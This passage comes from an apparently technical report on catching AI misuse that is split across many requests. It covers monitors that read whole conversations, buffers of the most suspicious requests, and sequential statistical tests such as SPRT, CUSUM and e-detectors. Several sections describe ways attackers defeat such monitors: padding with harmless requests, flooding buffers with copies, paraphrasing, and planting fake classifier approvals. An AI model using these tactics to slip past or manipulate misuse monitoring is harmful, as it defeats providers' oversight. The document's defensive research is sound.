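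For testing, Yueh-Han and colleagues turned harmful tasks into series of innocent-looking steps, which people checked. They counted a flag as a success if it came no later than the step at which the harm became achievable. They found that mixing random harmless tasks in with the steps made the attacks harder to recognize.

Pramod and colleagues reran all nine prompts in 2026 with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The simplest prompt had an AUC of 0.945 and caught 94% of harmful conversations, at a false alarm rate of at most 10% per conversation. That is close to the result of their own monitor that reads whole conversations. The timing was much worse, with the first flag falling between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only 14% of harmful conversations. Most other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Of 21 early flags the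 researchers inspected from their monitors, one had nothing harmful before it.

Pramod and colleagues also ran their main monitors on newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. One test used copies of harmful conversations in which the assistant refuses to take the first harmful step. On most of the ten monitor models, monitors meant to judge only the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. A provider that scores accounts might disagree, because a refused attempt is still evidence about the user.

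### Choosing what the model reads

A conversation usually fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, but an account's history may not. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which requests to show a monitoring model. They assumed that the provider can trace all of a user's requests across sessions and that the monitor has room for about 30 of them.

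The simpler method is a rolling window, which contains only the latest requests. It worked well when half of a user's requests were harmful. But an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests between the harmful ones that the earlier harmful requests drop out of the window before the later ones arrive.

The alternative is a buffer that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. The researchers score requests with the Llama Guard classifier they fine-tuned on split tasks. With each new request, a second model reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or benign. The system denies all further requests from a user labeled harmful.

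The experiment simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries each. Benign users had only benign queries. Each query from a harmful user had a fixed probability of being harmful, which the researchers varied. Adding the buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B as the reader, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The buffer helped the stronger reader far more, so a current model might do better still.

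Padding remained effective, though. Harmless queries no longer pushed the fragments out, but they still raised false alarms considerably for every classifier the researchers tried. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users that the buffer system flagged were really harmful. (The paper lists the remaining 81% to 87% as a false positive rate. It is actually the share of flags that were wrong, which is not the same as the share of innocent users flagged.)

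This precision hardly changed when harmful queries fell from one in ten to one in 4,000. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also be an artifact of the test. If these users also had at most 400 queries each, then at one in 4,000 at least 90% of the users labeled harmful had no harmful query. A system can catch 90% of such users only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision is then roughly the share of users labeled harmful in the test. The AUC figures are probably better evidence.

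The experiment also didn't compare the buffer with a plain sum of the same scores. In the illustrative example, with independent requests and an attack fraction of 20%, counting amber marks over 400 requests would rank a misusing account above an innocent one 99.8% of the time. Real requests fit these assumptions less neatly, but a provider should try the sum before it pays for a reader.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared detectors that group sessions by user ID, using 336 scenarios and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge read each session separately, precision was 96.2% but recall was only 44.6%. When it read the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, recall rose to 72.0% and precision fell only slightly, to 94.5%.

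An attacker can flood such a buffer. When Isak and Dressman copied one attack session's messages 25 times, the copies took up places that other stages of the attack needed, and recall fell from 59% to 43%. Recall didn't fall steadily (it was 71% with 15 copies), so the size of the decline is uncertain. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor removes duplicates, which stops the simplest version of this attack, but an attacker could still paraphrase the messages.

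The largest context windows now hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, but in tests by Azarafrooz (2026), a good selection of text worked better than more text. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* compared Claude models given the full log of all sessions with Claude models given a buffer of 50 selected fragments. On a harder set of attacks, with softened wording, the models given the full log lost about half their recall, even though the log fit easily in the context window, while the models given the buffer kept theirs. Each set had only 54 scenarios and the prompts were first drafts, so the results suggest a pattern but don't measure it reliably.

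Unlike arithmetic on scores, a monitor that reads the requests can also be manipulated by what the attacker writes in them. Azarafrooz's benchmark includes attacks in which harmless messages from separate sessions combine into an instruction to the monitor. When Brown and colleagues had people attack their 2026 monitor, some planted fake classifier results and approvals in their requests. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%.

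### Scores that carry no information

None of the numerical rules can help if the fragments score exactly as ordinary requests do. Suppose the illustrative classifier marks 2% of attack requests amber, the same share as for ordinary requests. Each request then contributes ln 1 = 0 nats, so the total is still zero after 10,000 requests. More generally, any alarm rule amounts to a list of score histories that set off the alarm. If misusing accounts produce every possible history exactly as often as innocent accounts do, the rule flags the same share of both groups.

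The data processing inequality states that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. Azarafrooz uses it to argue that monitors should look at users' requests instead of the logs of what happened later, because each step from a person's goal to a request, an action and a log entry can only lose information about the goal. A request classifier adds another such step by reducing a whole request to one number, and no rule that uses only these numbers can recover the information lost.

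Corll tested the weighted average and the new formula on two public datasets of attacks in deliberately innocuous language. Both had a recall of 0% because the phrase lists gave these attacks no useful scores to accumulate.

Nearly uninformative scores are not much better in practice than fully uninformative ones. If the illustrative classifier marked 4% of attack requests amber, the account with an attack fraction of 20% would have 2.4% of its requests marked amber instead of 2%. The evidence rate would be 0.0004 nats per request, and reaching 11.5 nats would take about 30,000 requests instead of 430.

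The argument applies to whole histories of scores, which leaves one loophole. Attack requests might be scored amber as often as ordinary ones, but in tighter bursts. A rule that uses the order of the scores could detect that difference, but a plain sum couldn't.

Because a language model reads the text of requests, it isn't limited by their scores unless those scores determine which requests it receives. Suppose an attack consists of four fragments among 400 requests, and the fragments' scores look ordinary. A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring requests is then no more likely to contain the fragments than a random sample of 30. The chance that it contains all four is about 3 in 100,000, so even a perfect model would almost never receive all the requests it needs to piece together the attack.

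### Features of requests taken together

A feature that belongs to several requests at once, such as a shared target or steps that complement each other, can help. In an abstract example, again with invented numbers, every account sends two requests, one for step A on some computer system and one for step B on some system. For innocent accounts these are unrelated tasks, and the two systems are the same only 1% of the time. An attacker needs both steps on the same system, so for attackers they always match. If the attackers' targets are otherwise as varied as everyone else's, even a perfect classifier of single requests could not distinguish attackers from innocent accounts. But a match between the two systems has a likelihood ratio of 100, or 4.6 nats.

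To use this, a provider has to store more than scores. It could record the system or software each request concerns and the kind of step requested, then select requests for review by target instead of by score. Once the provider has measured how often the resulting feature appears in innocent accounts, it can include the feature in the account score like any other evidence.

Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, looks for complementary steps. Experts first divide each known attack into components. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords and an email template. A language model reads the assistant's outputs from each session and lists the components the user has obtained. Magnet combines these lists for each account, counting each component only once. It flags the account when the combined list contains a set share of any one attack's components.

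Magnet's recall was 75.0%, only slightly better than the 20-message buffer's 72.0%, and its precision was about the same. It can find only attacks that an expert has written down in advance, and the experiment covered just two, phishing and a firebomb. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to recognize fragments of the same hidden goal even when their wording has little in common, but it did not use accounts.

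Honest work can have joint features too. A web developer may well build a login form, an email template and a server for the same client within a month. The innocent conversations in the Magnet experiment came from general ChatGPT logs and failed attack attempts, so they probably included few such people. A union also never shrinks, so a long-standing customer may slowly accumulate the components of an attack from unrelated projects.

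Professional security testers are even harder to distinguish from attackers, because their steps complement each other and share a target by design. If 90% of them match in the abstract example, a match has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 for an account of that type. If an authorized tester and an intruder would send the same requests in the same order, the data processing inequality applies to the text as well, and no reader can tell them apart. The provider then needs information from outside the requests, such as proof that the customer has permission to test the system.

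## Sequential tests that decide as requests arrive

An account's score changes with every request, so a provider also has to decide how often to check it and what score is high enough to act on. Sequential tests let the provider check after every request, using limits designed for repeated checks. With a limit meant for a single check, innocent accounts would get hundreds of chances to exceed it by luck. If the provider instead checked only once, after a fixed number of requests, even an obvious attacker could continue until then.

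### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test or SPRT, in the 1940s. The provider first picks two error rates: α, the probability of flagging an innocent account, and β, the probability of clearing a misusing one. It then follows these steps:

1. Start the account's total at zero.
2. Add the log-likelihood ratio of each new request.
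3. Flag the account if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α).
4. Clear the account if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).
5. Otherwise, wait for the next request.

Suppose the provider flags an account when its likelihood ratio reaches an upper limit A. Every history that ends in a flag is then at least A times as probable under misuse as under ordinary use, so the test flags misusing accounts at least A times as often as innocent ones. It flags a share 1 − β of the misusing accounts, so it can flag at most (1 − β)/A of the innocent ones. Setting A to (1 − β)/α limits that share to α. The same argument gives the lower limit. Both error rates are approximate, because the total usually jumps past a limit rather than landing exactly on it.

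For the illustrative account with an attack fraction of 20%, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1 give limits of 6.80 and −2.30 nats. Flagging an account therefore takes at least seven amber marks, and clearing one takes at least 56 requests. About 90% of misusing accounts reach the upper limit and 10% reach the lower, so their average final total is 0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30, or 5.89 nats. Dividing by the evidence rate of 0.0267 nats per request gives an average of about 220 requests. The same calculation for an innocent account gives about 122 requests. A test applied only once per account would need about 410 requests from every account to match these error rates.

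Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, either for misusing accounts or for innocent ones (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). The proof assumes that observations are independent and that every account follows one of two known distributions. A 1981 result extends this approximately to dependent data when the error rates are small, as long as the average log-likelihood ratio per observation settles to a fixed value. But an account that fits neither hypothesis can take longer to classify. If 3.7% of its requests are amber, its total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and a decision takes about 340 requests on average.

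An α of 0.001 per account also produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If one account in 100,000 misuses the service, the test flags about 110 innocent accounts for each misusing account it catches.

### An account that turns bad

The SPRT assumes that an account is either innocent or misusing the service throughout its history. This assumption suits accounts opened for misuse but works poorly for stolen or repurposed ones, because the test will probably have cleared them long before the misuse begins.

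Removing the lower limit doesn't solve this. After 5,000 innocent requests, the illustrative account's total is about −94 nats. If the account then starts misusing the service at an attack fraction of 20%, the total takes about 3,500 requests to return to zero and about 250 more to reach 6.80.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, published in 1954, prevents the total from falling below zero:

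1. Start W at zero.
2. For each new request with log-likelihood ratio z, replace W with max(0, W + z).
3. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

This amounts to running one SPRT after another with a lower limit of zero, and the provider needs to store only one number per account. In the illustrative example, an amber mark raises W by 1.10, and 27 requests without one bring it back to zero. An innocent account has an amber mark about every 50 requests, so W usually gets back to zero before the next one. A misusing account has one about every 17 requests, and the marks pile up. The account that made 10,000 innocent requests and then 500 at an attack fraction of 20% had a plain total of −175. Its W would be about 13. (Letting old evidence fade gradually is an alternative to this hard floor.)

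*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, describes W another way, as the highest total the provider could get by starting the sum at any point in the account's history, or zero if every such total is negative. The test therefore estimates when the misuse began as well as whether it did. If an alarm goes off, the requests made since W was last zero are the ones to review first.

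### False alarms and delay

CUSUM never clears an account, and with enough requests an innocent account will reach any threshold by chance, so there is no false-alarm probability α to choose. The usual measure is the average run length, the mean number of innocent requests before a false alarm. For a CUSUM that adds log-likelihood ratios and raises an alarm at threshold h, the average run length is at least e^h, which follows from a more general theorem in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022).

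The cost of a high threshold is a longer detection delay. Once misuse starts, W rises by the evidence rate per request on average, so

detection delay ≈ h / evidence rate

For the illustrative account this gives:

| Threshold h (nats) | Average run length, at least | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1,000 requests | 258 requests |
| 9.2 | 10,000 requests | 344 requests |
| 11.5 | 100,000 requests | 430 requests |
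| 13.8 | 1 million requests | 517 requests |
| 16.1 | 10 million requests | 603 requests |

Raising the threshold by 2.3 nats makes the guaranteed run length ten times longer but adds only 86 requests to the delay. A weak classifier therefore delays detection more than a high threshold does, because halving the evidence rate doubles the delay.

The guarantee is also conservative. With independent requests and exactly the amber rates assumed here, the true average run length at h = 13.8 is roughly 75 million requests. One reason is that only about one innocent request in 110 starts a new climb from zero. A provider that fully trusted its model could lower h to 9.5, still average about a million innocent requests per false alarm, and cut the delay to about 355 requests. But Shin and colleagues warn that calculating such a tight threshold is hard unless the innocent distribution is known and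 stable, or the provider has a good sample of it.

All these figures get worse when requests resemble one another. If the provider divides the evidence by 6.7, as in the earlier example of sessions with a correlation of 0.3, the delay at h = 13.8 grows from 517 requests to about 3,500.

CUSUM's optimality result concerns worst-case delay. Gary Lorden proposed judging a test by its average delay when misuse begins at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. For CUSUM, that is a history that leaves W at zero. Lorden showed in 1971 that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible for the same average run length approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion at any false alarm rate, and *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes that Ya'acov Ritov gave another proof in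 1990. The exact result applies to a slightly modified version of CUSUM that applies the floor just before adding each new term. Like the SPRT's optimality, these results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

A classifier that judges single requests resembles the Shewhart chart, a tool from industrial quality control that compares only the latest observation with a limit. Xie and colleagues explain that this chart is optimal for a different aim, maximizing the probability of detecting a change at the moment it happens. That aim makes sense when one observation can be decisive, but an attacker who splits a workflow across many requests avoids sending a decisive one.

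### When the misuse distribution is unknown

The calculations so far assume that 6% of a misusing account's requests are classified as amber. A provider doesn't know the attack fraction or how often its classifier recognizes real fragments, and a test tuned to the wrong rate can be slow or miss the misuse entirely. Srivastava, Pasqualetti and Bullo (2012), in *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection*, describe a similar problem in which vehicles patrol several regions and each region has its own CUSUM. If only the distribution under normal conditions is known, they suggest a weighted CUSUM or a generalized likelihood ratio.

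**Generalized likelihood ratios.** This method estimates the misuse rate from the account's own requests. For every possible starting point, the provider finds the amber rate above 2% that best fits the requests since then, and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. Suppose 8 of an account's last 40 requests are amber. The log-likelihood ratio for those 40 requests is 7.5 nats if the test assumes a rate of 6%, and 11.9 nats if it uses the observed 20%.

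Using the best-fitting rate always exaggerates the evidence. A single amber mark, taken alone, best fits a rate of 100%, so it counts for 3.9 nats instead of 1.10. Four in a row count for 15.6, above the threshold of 13.8, and an honest developer debugging a crash could easily produce them. The provider therefore needs a higher threshold or a minimum number of requests. It also has to assume a family of distributions that fits both innocent and misusing accounts. Shin and colleagues add that memory and computing time grow with the length of the history. Looking only at a recent window avoids this growth, but the best window length depends on how much misuse changes the scores, which the provider doesn't know.

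**Mixtures.** A provider can instead run several tests side by side, each tuned to a different attack fraction. For example, it could choose 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which correspond to amber rates of 3%, 4%, 6% and 12%. It converts each test's W back into a likelihood ratio, e^W, and averages the four ratios. The average is at least a quarter of the largest ratio, so the provider loses at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, of evidence compared with picking the best of the four tests in advance. At an attack fraction of 20%, making up 1.4 nats takes about 52 more requests.

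Mixtures are easier to trust than a generalized likelihood ratio because the averaging preserves the guarantee on average run length, but they still need an accurate model of innocent requests. The number of tests depends on the threshold and on how much misuse differs from ordinary use, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

**Rank-based CUSUM.** *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) describes a method that needs only a clean sample of normal data, with no model of misuse. For each new observation, it finds p, the share of normal observations that are at least as unusual, and adds ln(c/p) to a CUSUM, where c is a level chosen in advance. If c is 5%, a request that scores higher than 99% of normal requests adds 1.6, and one with a median score subtracts 2.3.

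This works well for an anomaly that makes every observation unusual, but much less well for a few attack fragments among ordinary requests. With c at 5%, an innocent request lowers the total by 2.0 on average. If 20% of requests belong to the attack, those requests would typically have to rank around the top one in 60,000 innocent scores to stop the total from falling. A higher c helps, but above about 37%, the totals for innocent accounts start to drift upward too. Kurt and colleagues recommend a test with an explicit model when one fits the data well, since such tests are usually more powerful.

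Their estimate of the false alarm period assumes independent data from a distribution that doesn't change. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) applied such a test to the radio transmitters that ships use to identify themselves, and found that the false alarm guarantee failed across days. Customers' work probably changes at least as much as a ship's transmitter, so a provider would need to keep its sample of innocent scores up to date.

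**Betting tests.** A newer approach treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each request that its score will be higher than the innocent average. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and that average is μ, each request multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (score − μ)

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the account is innocent, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds 1. A quantity with this property is called an e-value, and one that keeps it whenever the provider chooses to stop is an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes to test claims about an AI model while the auditor is still choosing what to check. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the probability that an innocent account's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

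If the illustrative classifier's amber marks score 1 and all other requests score 0, μ is 0.02. With λ at 2.04, an amber mark multiplies the money by 3 and any other request multiplies it by 0.959, the same likelihood ratios used in the SPRT. A provider that didn't know the attack fraction might bet more cautiously. With λ at 1, the logarithm of the money rises on average by 0.022 per request under misuse instead of 0.0267, so reaching 13.8 takes about 628 requests instead of 517.

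With a real classifier, which returns a range of scores, the provider needs to know only the average score for innocent accounts, not the full distribution. But the method may waste information. If very high scores almost never come from innocent accounts, a likelihood ratio can give those scores enormous weight, while the betting formula can't.

If an account may turn bad later, the provider starts a new bet at every request. An e-detector combines these bets, either by taking the largest, as in CUSUM, or by adding them up, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold of 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α. At the same threshold, the sum never raises the alarm later than the maximum, so they recommend the sum when only this general guarantee is available. As an example, they applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball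 team's scoring margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average had been −1 or worse. The test detected the team's improvement in early 2015, some months after LeBron James returned.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that an e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of raising a false alarm within an innocent account's first t requests. Without such a bound, a detector could have a long average run length because a few very long runs offset many early false alarms. The ordinary CUSUM is also an e-detector, so with h = 13.8 its chance of a false alarm within 10,000 requests is at most 1%, though an account may send many more requests than that over its lifetime.

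Betting tests don't require independent requests, but the innocent average must hold at every step, given everything that came before, and not just overall. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses betting to certify the reliability of AI agents, gives an extreme counterexample in which every outcome has the right success rate but all the outcomes are identical. Milder dependence is common in ordinary work. If half of the requests that follow an amber mark are also amber, betting against an average of 2% after an amber mark isn't fair, and an innocent developer's score can climb quickly. The provider can fix this by updating μ from the recent requests before each bet, but it needs good data on how innocent sessions unfold.

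| Method | Assumption about misuse | Assumption about innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | One known distribution | One known distribution |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | A family of distributions with unknown parameters | A known distribution, usually from the same family |
| Mixture of CUSUMs | Something close to one of the chosen alternatives | One known distribution |
| Rank-based CUSUM | Scores that are persistently unusual | A clean, stable sample with independent scores |
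| Betting e-detector | A higher average score | An average that holds at every step |

A mixture is probably the best starting point for a provider with a decent sample of innocent traffic and little confirmed misuse. The provider can also build the mixture from betting tests if it trusts its estimate of the average for innocent traffic more than its estimate of the full distribution.

### Precedents in computer security

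Security researchers have used these tests where single observations are unreliable. Mainuddin, Duan and Dong (2024), in *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used them to look for internet-connected household and industrial devices that malware had taken over. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. One trained only on a device's normal traffic reproduces unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error marks the traffic as anomalous. The researchers passed this yes-or-no result to an SPRT for each device.

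The system was tested on a public dataset of normal traffic and traffic from two malware families, Mirai and Bashlite. Adding the SPRT cut the average false positive rate from about 3.57% to about 0.5%, and the system needed fewer than five observations on average to detect a compromised device. Accumulating a few observations clearly helped, though the two rates may not be strictly comparable, because the autoencoder judges each data point separately while the SPRT makes one decision from several.

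*SweepSketch* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect carpet bombing, a flood of internet traffic spread over many addresses. The event it monitors occurs for about 3.45% of normal packets and 90% of attack packets. At those rates, each attack packet supplies about 2.7 nats of evidence on average, roughly 100 times the evidence rate of the illustrative account. If the attack moves to a new target with every packet, the alarm goes off on the second packet.

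The main difference from AI requests is that infected devices and traffic floods behave very differently from normal devices and traffic, whereas most requests in a split workflow look like ordinary work. Normal behavior is also easier to define for a device. Mainuddin and colleagues could train a separate model for each device because the devices perform a few simple functions with little human involvement. A customer's work is far more varied, and a customer who wants to avoid detection can reword requests or mix in harmless ones.

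Fraudulent ratings are a closer comparison, because the evidence belongs to accounts and arrives slowly. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) looked for manipulated ratings on Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders rate their trust in one another. A CUSUM that reduced each rating to a yes-or-no signal had an AUC of 0.749 across eight types of attack, compared with 0.704 for a simple moving average. But a CUSUM that treated the ratings as continuous did worse than the moving average on several types of attack, because 56% of the ratings had the same value after the usual conversion and a continuous distribution fit them poorly. A request classifier that gives most requests nearly the same low score could cause the same problem, which is a reason to bin its scores first.

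### Uses on language-model traffic

No published study seems to run an SPRT or a CUSUM on the request histories of language-model accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 sums the highest scores. Pramod and colleagues call one of their monitors "sequential", but it is a language model that rereads the conversation.

The nearest published use, *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tries to detect jailbreaks that develop over several messages within a single conversation. The system uses the internal activity of the model under attack to estimate at each turn how likely the model is to comply with a harmful request. It converts the estimate to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and feeds the result to a CUSUM. If the CUSUM total is high but still below the threshold, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue.

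On the main test set, the full system caught 88.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Its alarms came an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied. Without the CUSUM, the system wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations, but it caught 93.8% of the attacks and raised the alarm earlier. The CUSUM made the system more cautious, but the comparison doesn't show whether a stricter threshold without a CUSUM would have done just as well.

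The method wouldn't transfer directly to accounts. It subtracts the average score for harmless conversations, so a harmless turn changes the total by zero on average. Because the total can't fall below zero, it tends to rise slowly. This hardly matters in conversations of about five turns, but over thousands of requests it would eventually cause false alarms. They would come much sooner than with a CUSUM that adds log-likelihood ratios, which are negative on average for harmless requests. A provider would have to subtract more than the average or calibrate the scores first.

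Other researchers have applied CUSUM to even shorter stretches of text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs it over the tokens of a single prompt to find text that an attacker has added by automated search. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the betting formula with a floor to detect when a model's output is degenerating, for example by repeating itself.

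*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how much accumulating evidence helps a detector raise an alarm soon after a model starts making things up in the middle of an answer. A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed signals took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, while a better model of each token, with no memory of earlier tokens, took 18. Accumulating evidence accounted for about a quarter of the total improvement over a simple linear detector, and better scores accounted for most of the rest. Accumulation should matter more for accounts, because a single request gives so little evidence, but a provider that can improve its request scores may gain more from that than from a better sequential test.

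Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that change detection should become a standard tool for deployed AI systems. The proposal mainly concerns changes in a system's behavior, such as how often it refuses requests, though Xie mentions hostile patterns of use as one possible cause. Xie also warns that users adapt to earlier answers and that model updates can shift the results. An update to the classifier could be especially troublesome for account scores. If it raised the illustrative amber rate for ordinary requests from 2% to 4%, every innocent account's W would start to rise, and a threshold of 13.8 would produce false alarms across the whole customer base after several thousand requests per account.

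## How false alarms grow with an account's history

Every request from an innocent account can trigger a false alarm. A rule that almost never flags a new customer may be likely to flag that same customer at least once over 100,000 requests. Some rules eventually flag everyone who keeps using the service, while under others the cumulative risk of a false alarm stops growing.

### Plain counts

If the provider flags an account at its 20th amber mark, it ends up flagging heavy users. In the illustrative example, an innocent account gets there after about 1,000 requests, and a misusing account with an attack fraction of 20% gets there after about 333. That difference helps only if the two accounts send requests at about the same rate. An innocent developer whose software sends 500 requests a day reaches the limit in two days, while an attacker who sends ten a day takes about a month.

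An innocent account's risk of a false alarm rises steeply as it makes more requests. Its chance of having at least 20 amber marks is about 0.3% after 500 requests, 53% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 2,000. Any total that can only rise has the same problem.

### Independent checks

The provider could start the count again every month. Each month is then a separate check with fresh data. If each check has a probability a of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n checks is

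1 − (1 − a)^n

An innocent customer who sends 500 requests a month has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each month. That adds up to 3.5% over a year and 16.5% over five years. The risk grows almost in proportion to time at first, and slows only because it can't exceed 100%. To keep the five-year risk at 1% per account, the provider would need to lower the monthly risk to about one in 6,000.

### Significance tests repeated after every request

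A more careful provider might compare the account's amber rate with the expected 2% and flag the account if the excess is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, an innocent account has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. But that limit applies to a single test, run after a number of requests chosen in advance. If the provider tests after every request and acts on the first significant result, an innocent account has many chances to be flagged.

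Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. The last two columns of the table below show their results, as reprinted in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. The second column shows the values from the formula for independent checks.

| Tests at the 5% level | If the tests were independent | Normally distributed data | Yes-or-no data |
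|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The real probabilities are lower than the formula's because each test reuses almost all the data from the one before. Yes-or-no data also gives fewer false alarms early on, since a handful of observations can't reach significance. Even five heads in a row from a fair coin have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. Amber marks are also yes-or-no data but are much rarer than heads, so the last column is only a rough guide to them.

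These tests also count results that are too low, which a provider would ignore. For normally distributed data the two directions are equally likely, so at least half of the 37.4% would remain after 100 tests. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical practice, simulated a school experiment with tests at 100 points along the way and got nearly the same total, with a false positive in 37.6% of runs.

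The probability of a false alarm keeps rising with repeated testing. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives it as 53% after 1,000 tests and 100% if testing never ends. This follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. At any one moment, an innocent account's excess of amber marks is probably below 2 standard errors, the usual unit of chance variation. But the excess in standard errors after 100,000 requests has little to do with its value after 1,000, because the first 1,000 requests are only 1% of the data by then. The account therefore keeps getting what amounts to a fresh draw, and with endless draws its excess will eventually pass any fixed limit.

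The law also implies that the extremes grow as the square root of 2 ln(ln n), which is about 2.0 standard errors at 1,000 requests, 2.3 at a million and 2.6 at a trillion. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes I. J. Good's remark that the iterated logarithm "increases with fabulous slowness", which Good thought made the objection theoretical rather than practical. That may be fair for a very strict test, but at the 5% level the figures for 10 and 100 tests are already a practical problem.

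Pocock's solution makes each test stricter. To keep the total false alarm probability at 5%, ten tests should each use a significance level of 1.06%, and twenty tests a level of 0.75%. But the number of tests has to be fixed in advance, and an AI account has no planned last request. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance level works for a test of unlimited length.

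### A cap that lasts for the account's lifetime

A likelihood-ratio test can cap the probability of a false alarm, however long an account's history gets. The provider adds up the log-likelihood ratios from the account's first request onward, never resets the total or clears the account, and raises an alarm if the total reaches h. The probability that an innocent account ever sets off the alarm is then at most e^(−h) by Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 work.

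The proof is short, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives a formal version. It uses the likelihood ratio itself, which is e raised to the total:

1. An innocent account's ratio starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average. In the illustrative example, a request multiplies it by 3 with a probability of 2% and by 0.959 with a probability of 98%, and 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1.
2. Freeze each account's ratio when it first reaches e^h, or after N requests if it hasn't reached e^h by then. The average across innocent accounts is still 1, because stopping a fair game early doesn't make it profitable.
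3. Let p be the share of innocent accounts that reached e^h. They contribute at least p × e^h to the average, and the other accounts can't contribute less than zero.
4. So p × e^h is at most 1, and p is at most e^(−h). This holds for every N, so it holds for an account's whole lifetime.

Most of the risk of a false alarm comes early in an account's history. After 1,000 requests, the illustrative innocent account has an average total of −19. If the threshold h is 6.9, an account at that total would have to climb almost 26 nats to set off a false alarm, and the probability that it ever does is below one in 100 billion.

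The actual probability of a false alarm is usually somewhat lower than the cap. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly where the difference comes from. Part of it comes from the ratio overshooting the threshold, and part from histories that haven't reached the threshold by the time monitoring ends. A third part appears only if the ratio falls on average, which a true likelihood ratio doesn't do for innocent accounts. One example in the paper tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a threshold of 20 and therefore a cap of 5%. Within 150 tosses, a fair coin sets off a false alarm 2.95% of the time.

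Lowering the threshold from 20 to about 13.2 uses up the full 5% false-alarm allowance and raises the chance of detecting the biased coin within 150 tosses from 64% to 71%. But the lower threshold is valid only up to toss 150. A provider that kept monitoring beyond that point would lose the guarantee that the chance of a false alarm stays within 5%.

For the illustrative account, such an adjustment would gain little if the guarantee must cover the account's whole lifetime. The ratio can cross the threshold only on an amber mark, which triples it, so it never overshoots by more than a factor of three. The true lifetime probability of a false alarm is therefore at least a third of e^(−h). Closing this gap completely would lower h by at most 1.1 nats and shorten the delay by about 41 requests.

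The real cost of the lifetime cap is the protection that a long innocent history gives an account that later turns bad.

### The growing risk under CUSUM

CUSUM removes that protection, but it also gives up the lifetime cap. Every request is a possible new starting point for its total, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to e^(−h) for each one. Adding up these limits over n requests gives the bound that Ramdas proved for e-detectors in general:

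probability of a false alarm within n requests ≤ n × e^(−h)

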